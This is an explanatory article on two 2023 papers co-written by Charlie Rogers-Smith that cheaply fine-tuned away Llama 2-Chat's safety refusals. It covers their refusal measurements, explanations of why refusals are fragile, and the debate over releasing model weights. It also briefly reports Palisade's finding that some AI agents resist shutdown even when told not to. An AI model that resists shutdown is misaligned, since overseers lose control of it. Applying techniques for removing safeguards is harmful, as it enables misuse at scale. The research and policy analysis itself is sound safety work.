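# Charlie Rogers-Smith on removing safety fine-tuning from open models, and on alignment careers

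## Who Charlie Rogers-Smith is and what safety fine-tuning does

Charlie Rogers-Smith wrote a widely used 2022 guide to careers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He also co-wrote two 2023 papers on what happens to an AI model's safety training once anyone can download the model. The papers are about Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models that Meta trained to refuse harmful requests and released in July 2023.

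Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model, such as Llama 2-Chat, is one whose weights anyone can download. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, undid the safety training of the middle-sized version of Llama 2-Chat, which has 13 billion weights. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did the same for versions up to the largest, which has 70 billion. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights fixed. Each team spent less than $200.

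### The guide and Palisade Research

Rogers-Smith's guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, came first. He published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, and it also appeared on LessWrong on 4 June 2022. Much of the informal discussion of AI risk takes place on these two sites. He wrote the guide for people who already know the arguments for alignment research but have not started doing any. He says that the researcher Neel Nanda helped him begin it and that he copied some of the material from Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Buck Shlegeris and others in the field. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives advice on high-impact work, thanks him for "his help, and his article" in its career review *AI safety technical research*.

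Rogers-Smith doesn't name an employer in the guide, but he mentions that he had burned out while trying to work on alignment. In *All of Charlie Rogers-Smith's Comments + Replies*, the Effective Altruism Forum's collection of his comments, he refers to an earlier piece he wrote on how to run effective-altruism groups. Both Llama 2 papers give his affiliation as Palisade Research, without a job title.

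Palisade Research is a nonprofit that studies the offensive hacking capabilities of AI systems and how far people can control the most advanced ones. Its executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, is the last-named author on both papers and earlier helped build the information security programme at the AI company Anthropic. Palisade has since turned towards studying how AI agents behave. In *Help keep AI under human control*, its staff report that they found some agents resist shutdown even when told not to, and that they have briefed members of Congress.

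### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first, pre-training, they train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Pre-training is the expensive stage. Meta reported 368,640 hours of GPU time for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, and Gade and colleagues, assuming $1.50 an hour, put the computing cost at about $553,000. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant because it hasn't yet learned to treat a question as something to answer.

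In instruction tuning, the developer continues training the model on requests paired with good responses until it follows instructions. Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for both. People compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

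Ladish told Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, that a base model picks up plenty of examples of bad behaviour from the internet. Safety fine-tuning mostly teaches the model not to reproduce them, but doesn't delete what it learned. "It's not unlearning," he said. A little more training can therefore bring the behaviour back.

Daniel Filan, the host, pointed out that if refusal is such a thin layer over everything else, a developer should be able to add it as cheaply as someone else can remove it, which was far from Meta's experience. This asymmetry is well observed, but Ladish had no firm explanation for it and said he did not understand the mechanism. He guessed that the developer has to train for a great many cases because a model that has learned to refuse in one kind of conversation often fails to refuse in another.

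### The two safeguards, and the one that survives release

Gade and colleagues distinguish two main controls that developers use against misuse: moderation and filtering on their own services, and safety fine-tuning. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can screen what users type and what the model produces, using anything from a keyword list to a second language model.

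Once the weights are published, anyone running a private copy of the model can leave out the filter, which is separate software between the model and the user. Safety fine-tuning is included in the download because it changes the weights themselves, but whoever downloads the weights can change them again. A company with a closed model can keep outsiders away from the weights and still monitor the traffic. After Meta published Llama 2-Chat, the only safeguard left was the model's trained refusals, which were stored in the weights on other people's computers.

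Meta had put a good deal of work into those refusals. Gade and colleagues describe three steps:

1. In supervised safety fine-tuning, Meta trained the models on demonstrations of safe behaviour. For this step alone the company hired over 350 people, collected thousands of demonstrations and ran several rounds of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output) over a period of months.
2. Meta then trained a reward model specifically for safety and applied RLHF.
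3. In safety context distillation, Meta had the models answer prompts that carried an added reminder to be safe and responsible, then trained them on those answers. The aim is for a model to behave as if the reminder were there when it is not.

Meta then had human reviewers judge the tuned models' answers to 2,000 adversarial prompts. All three sizes of Llama 2-Chat committed significantly fewer safety violations than the models Meta compared them with, which included ChatGPT and several open models (Falcon, MPT and two sizes of Vicuna). Pranav Gade, *BadLlama*'s first author, wrote in a LessWrong comment that Meta had held back a 34-billion-weight version because the company could not get it to meet Meta's safety standard.

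So Llama 2-Chat was not easy to misuse just by typing requests into it, which is what the 2,000 prompts tested. They did not test whether its safety training would withstand someone retraining the model. Lermen and colleagues point out that Meta's paper on Llama 2 covers safety training and red-teaming in detail but does not discuss that threat.

### From the Llama 1 leak to two papers

The work began with Llama 1, the predecessor to Llama 2. Meta had offered its weights to researchers who applied for them, and within a couple of weeks someone had leaked them to the public. Ladish told Filan that he thought this was predictable, given that thousands of people had access. Llama 1 was a base model with no safety fine-tuning to remove, but the leak raised the question of whether someone could cheaply reverse the tuning of a safety-tuned model if its weights leaked. Ladish believed that most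 people would have guessed yes and that nobody had tested it.

Ladish took up the question in the summer of 2023 as a mentor at MATS, then called the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which pairs junior researchers with senior ones. Rogers-Smith had recommended the programme in his guide a year earlier. Gade and Simon Lermen were two of Ladish's fellows that summer. They started with Alpaca, a version of Llama 1 that a team at Stanford had trained to follow instructions and to refuse some harmful ones.

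The plan changed when Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. Ladish recalled thinking, "I know what we're doing now". Mark Zuckerberg had promised that safety would be a priority this time, and Ladish thought Meta's team had done "a pretty decent job". Llama 2's safety fine-tuning was a serious attempt by a large company, while Alpaca's refusals had been a side project at a university.

In *unRLHF*, their first public write-up, Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) recall that they had expected Meta to release only the chat versions of Llama 2 and were surprised when it released the base models too. A base model has no refusals to undo, so anyone who wanted an unrestricted Llama 2 could have started there. That makes removing refusals from the chat version look less important. Gade conceded in the comments that it is unsurprising that a base model can be trained to do anything, but argued that a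 model built on the chat version is more helpful and nicer to talk to because Meta has already trained it as an assistant. He based this on a handful of his own conversations, with the human ratings still to come.

Neither Gade nor Ladish had doubted that the attempt would work to some degree, but both said afterwards that they had not known how much it would cost.

*unRLHF* appeared on 12 October 2023. Two formal papers followed on 31 October, one by Gade and colleagues (Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish) and one by Lermen and colleagues (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish). Both teams revised their papers in May 2024. Rogers-Smith is credited on both papers but not on *unRLHF*.

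### What his name on the papers tells us

Lermen seems to have done most of the engineering on the LoRA paper. MATS, on its page for Lermen and colleagues, names him as the fellow. A companion post on LessWrong, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, attributes most of the work on the method to "just one engineer". Its writer, evidently Lermen, thanks Rogers-Smith, Ladish, Gade and Timothée Chauvin for "help and advice". But Rogers-Smith is the paper's second author, and when it became a talk at a workshop on secure language models at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, the organisers listed only Lermen and Rogers-Smith. He was probably more than an adviser, though his exact contribution is unclear.

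Opinions should be attributed to Rogers-Smith with the same caution. The papers end with advice to developers about releasing weights, which he presumably accepts as a co-author. The two forum posts use more combative language that should not be attributed to him, since he did not sign one and is thanked as a helper in the other. There is no known statement on open weights by Rogers-Smith alone. His comments on the Effective Altruism Forum concern community groups, social norms and mental health, and the comments collected under the same name on LessWrong concern self-love, the subject of an essay he had written. The case against release is therefore best treated as the joint position of the papers' authors. Ladish is the one who has defended it at length in public.

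### What the authors kept back

Lermen and colleagues saw two risks in showing that safety fine-tuning can be removed cheaply. Somebody might get hold of their altered model and misuse it, so they did not release the weights and took standard security precautions against theft. Somebody might also repeat the work, so they did not publish the training data or the exact methods. Gade and colleagues withheld their weights, training data and exact methods too, for fear of misuse. Gade wrote on LessWrong that he had at first wanted to say only that the removal was possible, with a few sample outputs. He added the cost because it strengthened the argument while revealing little about the method.

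The companion post to the LoRA paper gives the fullest reasoning. The team did not share the weights with anyone outside the research group, even privately. They also judged that a leak would do limited damage, because other developers had already published versions of Llama 2 trained to help with any task, including malicious ones. On replication, the team thought the basic idea, the cost and the results were enough to convince readers, but admitted that the work might still inspire imitators.

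These two judgements are slightly in tension. If people could already download unrestricted models of similar quality, withholding one more protected very little. There was a better case for keeping the method secret, because it would also work on later, more capable models.

Some readers thought the authors had still disclosed too much. One commenter on the companion post had confirmed the same weakness in private projects but published nothing because they had no remedy. They strongly downvoted both forum posts for explaining how the method works. Lermen argued that somebody first had to show clearly that current safety training does not withstand LoRA. Another commenter wanted more openness and asked for RefusalBench, the authors' test set of 783 harmful requests in seven categories, so that other researchers could test new models on it. The authors share it on request.

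Ladish's own worry faded with time. When Filan remarked that the papers were light on detail, Ladish said this was partly deliberate, but that many others had since done the same thing and published other methods. Filan recalled at least three papers from October 2023 alone that did essentially this. Outsiders cannot rerun the Palisade experiments exactly from the published details, so they can only judge the results by checking whether other teams, using their own data, found safety training as easy to remove.

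## What the two Llama 2 papers measured

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still give useless answers to them. Its other abilities may also have suffered, since fine-tuning for one purpose can damage them. Testing whether someone has usefully removed a model's safety fine-tuning therefore requires separate measures of its willingness to answer, the helpfulness of its answers and its general ability. Gade and colleagues measured all three on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat. Lermen and colleagues, who worked on versions with up to 70 billion weights, measured willingness and general ability.

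| | 13-billion-weight model | 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Phrase matching on AdvBench; three human judges on RefusalBench | Phrase matching on both test sets |
| Helpfulness | One human rater, plus one contractor's ranking | No formal measure |
| General ability | Eight standard benchmarks | Two standard benchmarks |

Both teams briefly fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat to comply with harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which for a 70-billion-weight model takes far more memory than a single GPU has. LoRA trains only a small set of added numbers and needs much less memory, so Lermen and colleagues could fine-tune the largest Llama 2-Chat on one GPU. Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning the smaller model without a memory-saving method like LoRA.

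### Refusals in the 13-billion-weight model

AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful instructions that another team had published earlier in 2023. Gade and colleagues gave it to the original Llama 2-Chat, to their altered version, BadLlama, and to WizardLM-uncensored. WizardLM-uncensored was a public model built on Llama 2 without safety guardrails, and was then the top-ranked "uncensored" model of its size on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The table shows the share of instructions that each model refused when given one, two or three attempts.

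| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 99.03% | 98.84% | 98.65% |
| WizardLM-uncensored | 13.26% | 5.00% | 2.11% |
| BadLlama | 2.11% | 0.38% | 0% |

On a single attempt, BadLlama refused about 11 of the 520 instructions and the original model refused about 515. Asking the original again changed almost nothing, but three attempts brought WizardLM-uncensored's refusal rate down to the rate BadLlama reached in one. By this measure, a user willing to ask three times gained little from BadLlama over WizardLM-uncensored, which was free to download.

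The researchers scored answers crudely, counting one as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "not ethical". This method misses refusals worded differently, and it wrongly counts answers as refusals when they open with a disclaimer and then comply. AdvBench is also repetitive, with 24 near-copies of one request about bombs, and it hardly covers large-scale harms such as biological weapons. Gade and colleagues cited these weaknesses as their reason for not checking the AdvBench answers more carefully and for building their own test set.

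The seven categories of RefusalBench are weapons, cybercrime, harassment, hate speech, homicide, other illicit activities and misinformation. Three human contractors judged whether each answer was a refusal. They saw the answers in random order and did not know which model had written each one. They disagreed in 3% of cases, which the authors settled. Llama 2-Chat refused almost every request. WizardLM-uncensored complied with 60% to 80% of requests, depending on the category. BadLlama complied with about 99.5% in most categories and 90% for hate speech.

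This is the best evidence in either paper that the refusals had gone, because it doesn't depend on a list of phrases. But RefusalBench has some of AdvBench's repetitiveness. Its 783 items came from a smaller handwritten set, with GPT-4 producing roughly ten variations on each request, so they cover perhaps 80 distinct ideas. The repetition makes little difference to a result this lopsided, but it would matter to anyone using the test set to compare two models with similar scores.

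### Whether the answers were any use

Gade and colleagues noticed that a model sometimes answers a slightly different and milder request instead of refusing, which they call a deflection. To catch deflections, they had one person rate every answer as completely unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1), with refusals scoring 0. BadLlama's average fell between moderately and very helpful, WizardLM-uncensored was moderately helpful, and Llama 2-Chat was at the bottom of the scale.

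Part of these gaps comes from how refusals were scored. Llama 2-Chat could hardly have scored above zero, because it almost never answered. WizardLM-uncensored lost points for every request it refused, so its lower average doesn't show that the answers it gave were worse. A contractor also ranked the three models' answers to each request and put BadLlama ahead of WizardLM-uncensored in every category except hate speech, where BadLlama nevertheless had the higher average score. Each exercise had only one rater, so nobody can tell whether this disagreement between the ranking and the scores is meaningful.

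A high score also means only that an answer looked helpful to the person reading it. The authors do not report that anyone checked whether the instructions were correct or would get a person further than a search engine would. They say the severity and scope of the harm Llama 2 could cause are unknown. Ladish told Filan in 2024 that the altered model would answer any question but was "just not that smart", so it wasn't much help for a lot of things.

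The fine-tuning that made BadLlama compliant left its general ability largely intact. On eight common benchmarks, it did slightly worse than Llama 2-Chat on most and slightly better on one, a set of science questions called OpenBookQA. These benchmarks test ordinary knowledge and reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how well the model performs harmful tasks.

### The 70-billion-weight model

Lermen and colleagues got much the same result with the largest Llama 2-Chat model. Their altered model refused 5 of AdvBench's 520 instructions, just under 1%. On RefusalBench, it refused 5 of 783 requests, while the original refused 744. The score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rose from 0.62 to 0.63. The score on HellaSwag, which tests common sense by having the model choose the most likely continuation of a short passage, rose from 0.82 to 0.83. These changes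 are too small to suggest that the model improved, but they show that it did not get noticeably worse.

The RefusalBench counts differ between the team's two accounts. In the companion forum post of October 2023, the altered model refuses 3 requests and the original refuses 618. The altered model's count is nearly the same in both accounts, but the original's refusal rate is 79% in one and 95% in the other. The team doesn't explain the difference in either account. Both include the same list of refusal phrases, so a longer list doesn't seem to be the cause, but phrase matching may still be, since it is sensitive to small differences in a model's wording. The higher figure is easier to believe, because human judges found that the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat refused nearly everything on the same test set.

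The other known changes between the October 2023 account and the May 2024 revision are minor. The team first reported that the 70-billion-weight model's refusal rate was less than 1% on both test sets, and the revised abstract gives it as "about 1%". The revision also adds Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral that came out after the first version of the paper. Lermen and colleagues undid its safety training too, so the weakness was not limited to Meta's methods.

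According to the companion post, a simple change to the prompt lowered the original Llama 2-Chat models' refusal rate on AdvBench to between 30% and 50%. With the same change, the retrained models refused none of the requests.

The paper has no equivalent of the smaller model's helpfulness ratings. The companion post gives only the team's impression from using the models, that the larger altered ones gave more relevant and better-reasoned answers than the smaller ones. This would be expected if the alteration left each model's underlying ability intact.

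### Over 2,700 times cheaper

The cost comparison rests on a short calculation from the GPU-hours that Meta reported for pre-training the 13-billion-weight model and the hourly price that Gade and colleagues assumed:

368,640 × $1.50 = $552,960

$552,960 ÷ $200 ≈ 2,765

Pre-training therefore cost over 2,700 times as much as removing the refusals, which cost at most $200. At the same hourly price, $200 buys about 133 GPU-hours. Gade and colleagues estimated that pre-training the whole Llama 2 family cost nearly $5 million.

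Both figures in this comparison cover only computing, not salaries. The comparison is also with the cost of making the whole model, rather than the cost of teaching it to refuse. Gade and colleagues don't estimate what Meta's safety training cost, but it involved hiring over 350 people, so it must have cost far more than $200. The ratio does show how much a downloader gets for free. Someone who could never have afforded to build Llama 2 could have a version without the refusals for $200.

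The price soon fell further. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) reported that removing the safety fine-tuning from Meta's next model, Llama 3, took one minute for the 8-billion-weight version and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-weight version on a single GPU. Volkov rounded the cost down to $0 in a project summary.

### Hidden or removed

Lermen and colleagues thought it likely that Llama 2-Chat could already produce harmful answers and that their fine-tuning drew them out. If so, safety training hides abilities rather than removing them. The short training run is one argument for this view, because a model that had lost its knowledge of chemistry or programming would have to relearn it, and 133 GPU-hours is very little time for that. Gade and colleagues also cite two experiments from 2023 in which other teams overcame Llama 2-Chat's refusals with very little training.

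The altered model's compliance with requests to infringe copyright is more direct evidence, because the training data contained no requests of that category. Filan suggested that training a model to be rude might not make it any more willing to help with a weapon that the trainer knows nothing about. Ladish replied that willingness did carry over, and that the altered model would answer questions on dangerous subjects missing from the training data. He called his example hypothetical but was confident that he could produce many real ones.

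Compliance on a new subject shows that the refusals were linked, so weakening some of them weakened the rest. It doesn't by itself show that the model had any dangerous knowledge, because a model can agree to help and then make something up. The papers do not settle whether it had such knowledge, which would have required comparing the accuracy of the base model, the chat model and the altered model on the same hazardous questions.

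In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested the question on models simple enough to inspect. They gave small networks a known ability, such as counting how often one letter occurs in a string, and then fine-tuned them to count a different letter. In some versions, they chose the fine-tuning data so that the new count always differed from the old one by a fixed amount. A network could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding that amount.

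The networks learned to do roughly this. They kept the old ability beneath a thin addition that the researchers call a wrapper. The researchers could often restore the ability by deleting a few weights or neurons, and a simple readout from inside the network still gave the old answers. A few steps of further training on the original kind of data also restored the ability. The researchers found supporting results in language models trained on short children's stories, which are more realistic than letter-counting networks but still very different from Llama 2.

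*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes an experiment in which researchers filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not acquire the knowledge, and it was hard to bring out with later fine-tuning. This contrast with the Llama 2 results is what one would expect if ordinary safety training leaves knowledge in place.

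Some evidence counts against the hidden-ability reading. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning has sometimes added new abilities, which a wrapper could not do. Neural networks also often lose old skills when they learn new ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning could be made to remove an ability permanently. The hidden-ability reading is therefore well supported for safety training of the kind Meta gave Llama 2-Chat, but it isn't a general rule about fine-tuning.

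### Why teaching refusal costs more than removing it

The wrapper account does not solve Filan's puzzle of why a thin layer of refusal should take more resources to add than to remove. Ladish guessed that refusal is "shallow over a pretty large surface area", all of which the developer has to cover. Removing it seems to take only a few examples, after which the model complies with nearly every kind of request. The guess does not explain why compliance spreads so much more easily than refusal does.

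Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that the answer lies in the amount of data behind each behaviour. A model sees vastly more text in pre-training than in alignment training. Suppose the pre-training data is k times as large as the alignment data, and someone then trains the model on a small amount of something else. Ji and colleagues derive, under simplifying assumptions, that the model's fit to both sets of data gets worse, but that its fit to the alignment data gets worse about k times as fast:

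dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model predicts the pre-training data and the alignment data, l is the amount of new training relative to the alignment data, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". The paper compares the pre-training data to a stiff spring and the alignment data to a weak one, joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, nearly all the stretching happens in the weak spring. On this account, everything the model learned in pre-training hinders a developer who teaches refusal and helps someone who removes it.

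Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 2 models and a Llama 3 model in stages, then trained later copies to imitate earlier ones and earlier copies to imitate later ones. Training later copies to imitate earlier ones gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. But on the safety data, the gap for the Llama 2 models was only 0.3% to 5.4%, far too small to explain the difference between Meta's effort and $200. More strikingly, models that had received more safety training behaved better at first but got worse faster once the researchers began training them on unsafe examples. This effect grew with the size of the model and the amount of pre-training. Ji and colleagues did not test it across a model's whole development, which they say would have cost too much. Two years later, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) used their account as theoretical grounding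 for why alignment is fragile.

The idea that a model simply springs back to its pre-training state fits the Palisade results imperfectly. Such a model would lose its assistant behavior along with its refusals, since Meta trained both with comparatively little data. BadLlama lost the refusals but still followed instructions, so the new training evidently pushed the model in a particular direction rather than just undoing Meta's fine-tuning.

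Neither paper claims to explain what happened inside the models. In the companion post, the team says it doesn't understand how LoRA undid the safety training and guesses that the added numbers may have switched off whatever parts of the network produce refusals. Researchers who study the inner workings of models still disagreed in August 2026, when *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) described conflicting accounts of how a model represents refusal internally. In all of these accounts, refusal depends on particular structures and is not spread evenly through the network.

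## The argument about releasing model weights

The two Llama 2 papers use their measurements to argue about when a company should publish a model's weights. The argument has four premises:

1. After publication, safety fine-tuning is the only safeguard left.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove it cheaply.
3. The developer cannot take the release back.
4. Later models will be able to do more harm than Llama 2.

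Only the premise about cost comes from the experiments. Other safeguards no longer apply because people who download the model run it on private machines, and a release is permanent because the files are easy to copy. The claim about later models is a forecast.

### Assessing releases or limiting them

Gade and colleagues urge developers to assess risks more thoroughly before releasing weights, and Lermen and colleagues want every assessment to cover what fine-tuning could make a model do. Neither team argues that Meta should have kept Llama 2 private. A developer could follow their advice and still publish the weights if it found little danger.

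Lermen goes further in the companion post on LessWrong. He asks Meta to reconsider publishing powerful models at all, and complains that it has released them without a risk analysis that outsiders can follow. He grants that public weights have benefits but expects future releases to do more harm than good, and argues that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution." He also thinks releases will come to threaten human survival as companies approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Rogers-Smith signed the two papers but not this post, so the post doesn't commit him to limits on distribution.

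Assessing a model before release is easy to justify. Removing the refusals costs so little compared with pre-training that any developer can afford to try it, and the developer can't act on the result after publishing the weights. Justifying limits on distribution requires weighing benefits against harms. Lermen writes that he considered both, but he doesn't estimate either.

### Whether Meta meant its safeguard to hold

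One reader of *unRLHF* thought it was unfair to Meta. The reader believed Meta wanted to give ordinary users a model that behaved well as downloaded, while leaving technical users free to change it. That would explain why the company also published base models, which have no refusals, and why it never tested whether anyone could train the refusals away. The reader wanted the authors to argue openly that developers should secure their models against retraining, instead of presenting the successful retraining as Meta's failure.

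Gade replied that a model can behave well as downloaded and still be easy to retrain. He said he wanted to show this to people without a technical background and to give decision-makers a baseline for what removal costs. The reader was probably right about Meta's intentions, but that makes assessment more important. If Meta never expected the refusals to withstand retraining, it could not learn from its safety tests on the chat models what a determined person could do with the download.

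Gade and colleagues list "uncensored" versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Falcon that developers had already published without guardrails, some with as many as 70 billion weights. One more unrestricted Llama 2 therefore added little danger. But these releases also show that some developers are committed to making and sharing such versions, and Gade and colleagues expect the same to happen to more capable models. That prospect matters more to a company deciding whether to publish its next model, because no unrestricted copy of that model exists yet.

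Closed models have weaknesses too. Qi and colleagues (2023), whose work Lermen and colleagues cite, weakened an OpenAI model's safety training through the company's public fine-tuning service. They also found that customers can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless data. A commenter on the companion post asked how much worse an altered open model was than a public chatbot, since a user can often disguise the purpose of a request. Lermen doubted that this would work for the worst requests and expected later models to detect the disguise. A company can keep improving the defences of a model it hosts, which it can't do for a copy that someone has downloaded.

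### How much harm a model adds

Critics of this kind of research ask about marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what search engines and other existing tools allow. Even a model that answers every dangerous question may add no marginal risk if the same answers are easy to find elsewhere. One commenter on the companion post argued that recipes for drugs and explosives were much easier to find with a search engine than to get from the models of 2023.

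Ladish accepts that marginal risk is the right test. He told Filan that if something takes five seconds to find on Google and two seconds with Llama, the difference is unimportant. He praised a Stanford policy paper, apparently *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor and colleagues (2024), for stressing the need for this comparison.

Neither Llama 2 paper makes that comparison. Gade and colleagues call Llama 2 "likely already capable" of causing harm at scale, but their experiments don't show it. They also note that criminals had had little time to use recent models. Lermen and colleagues were more careful and said there was considerable uncertainty about the scope of the risks from current models.

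Measuring marginal risk requires a trial with human participants. In the design Ladish described to Filan, one group attempts a task with a search engine and the other usual resources, and a second group also has the AI system. The difference between the groups' results measures what the system adds. Palisade was planning a similar test using hacking contests, comparing human teams with AI systems working alone and with people using AI. Ladish understood that RAND, a policy research organisation, was running a similar study on biological weapons.

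He expected the answer to depend on the field. Ladish once worked on biosecurity policy at Stanford, and he thinks the main thing holding back bioterrorism is a shortage of capable people who want to kill on a large scale. A model might multiply the number of capable people by ten, which could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how many of them have the motive. In computer crime, the motive clearly exists. Ransomware gangs already make money by locking people's files, and they will use AI if it helps, though nobody knows in advance how much it will help.

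Meta's testers gave some early evidence on this when they examined Code Llama, the programming model Meta released in 2023. One said that writing the code isn't usually what stops people from making malware, and that the models of the day couldn't produce advanced malware. Another thought a model could still help unskilled attackers produce working scripts by trial and error. Both were judging 2023 models, so their remarks are a poor guide to later ones.

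A search engine is also the wrong comparison for some harms. Gade thought the most likely misuse of the models at the time was phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or money) or propaganda on a large scale. Writing a fraudulent email takes no secret knowledge, but a model saves labour, so a fair test would compare its cost with the cost of paying people to write the same messages.

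Ladish complained that the Stanford paper left out AGI. He told Filan that if developers keep publishing stronger models, someone may eventually build AGI on top of them, or work out how to build it by studying them. He called this "the most important part" of the question, but admitted that people who share his concern often leave it out too because it is awkward to raise. A study of whether a model beats a search engine cannot detect this kind of risk. But Ladish didn't estimate how large the risk is, and he conceded that his account still had to explain why the leading companies didn't build AGI first.

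Ladish offered a second, more specific story. Suppose a company has made a very capable system safe but less powerful, and a competitor that has fallen behind gets hold of the weights. The competitor has a reason to remove the safety measures, because the system is more powerful without them. This applies to stolen weights as much as to published ones. Ladish did not fully believe the story, because he doubted that fine-tuning could make such a system safe.

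Both papers discuss future models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, relying on testimony that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to a US Senate committee in July 2023. He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would be able to supply all the missing steps in making biological weapons. That is one executive's extrapolation, and neither team had tested a model for this ability. Their broader claim that more capable models can do more harm is easier to accept, but it doesn't establish how soon the harm would outweigh the benefits of release.

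### Why permanence matters

Lermen and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall a published model if it later proves capable of catastrophic misuse after a little fine-tuning. This could happen because researchers often discover what a model can do months after its release. Lermen adds in the companion post that a safe open-weight model would have to withstand every attack that anyone invents later. A company that runs a closed model can respond to each new attack as it appears or withdraw the model.

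One commenter thought trying to limit releases was pointless, because anyone with file-sharing software can distribute a model. The Llama 1 leak showed that this is true of copies. But few organisations can afford to train the original, so the decision to publish it rests with them.

A harder problem is that one company's restraint achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model. Limits on distribution would therefore have to cover every developer able to train such a model. Lermen seems to accept this. He expected developers to keep publishing much more powerful models, and thought this would probably disrupt society significantly unless norms or government policy changed. He said he hoped to influence policymakers and the public as well as the companies.

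### What openness is good for

Public weights let other developers build on models that they could not afford to train. They also let outside researchers study a model's internals, which is impossible through a chat window. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both benefits and cite three studies from 2023 that needed this kind of access, including one on detecting when a model is lying. Their own experiments were also possible only because Meta had published the weights of Llama 2-Chat, which let outsiders show how fragile its refusals were.

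Lermen and colleagues counter that releasing a model's weights makes much safety research useless, because some people who download the model will not apply what researchers learn. This is overstated, because a method for overseeing AI systems still protects the users of every developer who adopts it, even if it does nothing about people who want an unsafe model.

A commenter on the companion post worried that without public weights, safety research would be left to a few private companies and would suffer. The commenter asked whether researchers could get access without exposing the weights to bad actors, for instance through cryptography. Lermen did not take up that idea, but pointed to researchers who support open release if developers can make the models harder to misuse. Lermen therefore left the worry about concentration largely unanswered. It is a serious objection to limiting distribution,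 but not to assessing a model before release.

Lermen also objects to calling these models "open source". People can read open-source code, find bugs and submit fixes, and he thinks nobody can do the same with 70 billion numbers. He is right that people cannot read the numbers in that way, but outsiders can still find faults by experiment, as he did. Fixing the faults is harder, because a developer who publishes a corrected version cannot make anyone delete the old one.

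### Safeguards that survive further training

Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive further training by someone who has the weights. Llama 2-Chat had almost none. If developers could build highly tamper-resistant models, the second premise of the argument against release would no longer be true.

Yang and colleagues (2023), who undid the safety training of several smaller models at about the same time, supported open release on the condition that developers find better protection. They suggested three approaches:

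- filtering harmful text out of the training data
- safety training that is harder to undo
- "self-destructing" models, which stop working properly when someone retrains them to do harm.

Henderson and colleagues (2023) had already built a self-destructing model, but it was a small model designed to analyse text rather than write it. Lermen and colleagues were unsure whether the idea would work on models like Llama.

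They were also doubtful about filtering, because the same knowledge can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A model that knows no biology can't help make a weapon or help a medical researcher. Lermen and colleagues knew of no technique that provably removes a dangerous ability without damaging the rest of the model. In the comments, Lermen explained that proof is hard because a developer would have to show that no method could bring the ability back.

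Llama 2-Chat's refusal training was easy to remove, but later evidence suggests that other safeguards may last longer. In the filtering experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, models pre-trained without hazardous biology were hard to teach it afterwards. This is weaker than the proof Lermen wanted, though, and the models were only about a tenth the size of the largest Llama 2. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from giving a model the missing information in a prompt.

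Filtering training data may protect better against rare catastrophes than against everyday abuse. A developer can try to filter out the biology of dangerous pathogens, but nobody can filter out the skills behind deception, harassment and disinformation, because people use the same skills in ordinary writing. Gade and colleagues expected deception, harassment and disinformation to be the most harmful uses of Llama 2.

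### Testing a model without its refusals

An ordinary safety test can't distinguish a model that refuses to give a dangerous answer from one that can't give it. Gade proposed that evaluators first remove the refusals and then measure what the model can do. If it still fails, it probably lacks the knowledge, perhaps because the developer filtered the training data well. If it succeeds, only the refusals were making it safe. In *unRLHF*, Gade and colleagues call such hidden abilities a "jailbreak overhang" and recommend tests that account for them.

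Removing a model's refusals does not show how much harm it could do with further training. Gade and colleagues did not try to make BadLlama good at deception or harassment, but they expected that fine-tuning for those purposes could make it significantly better at them. A full assessment would therefore include a serious attempt to train the model for harmful tasks, as a well-resourced attacker might.

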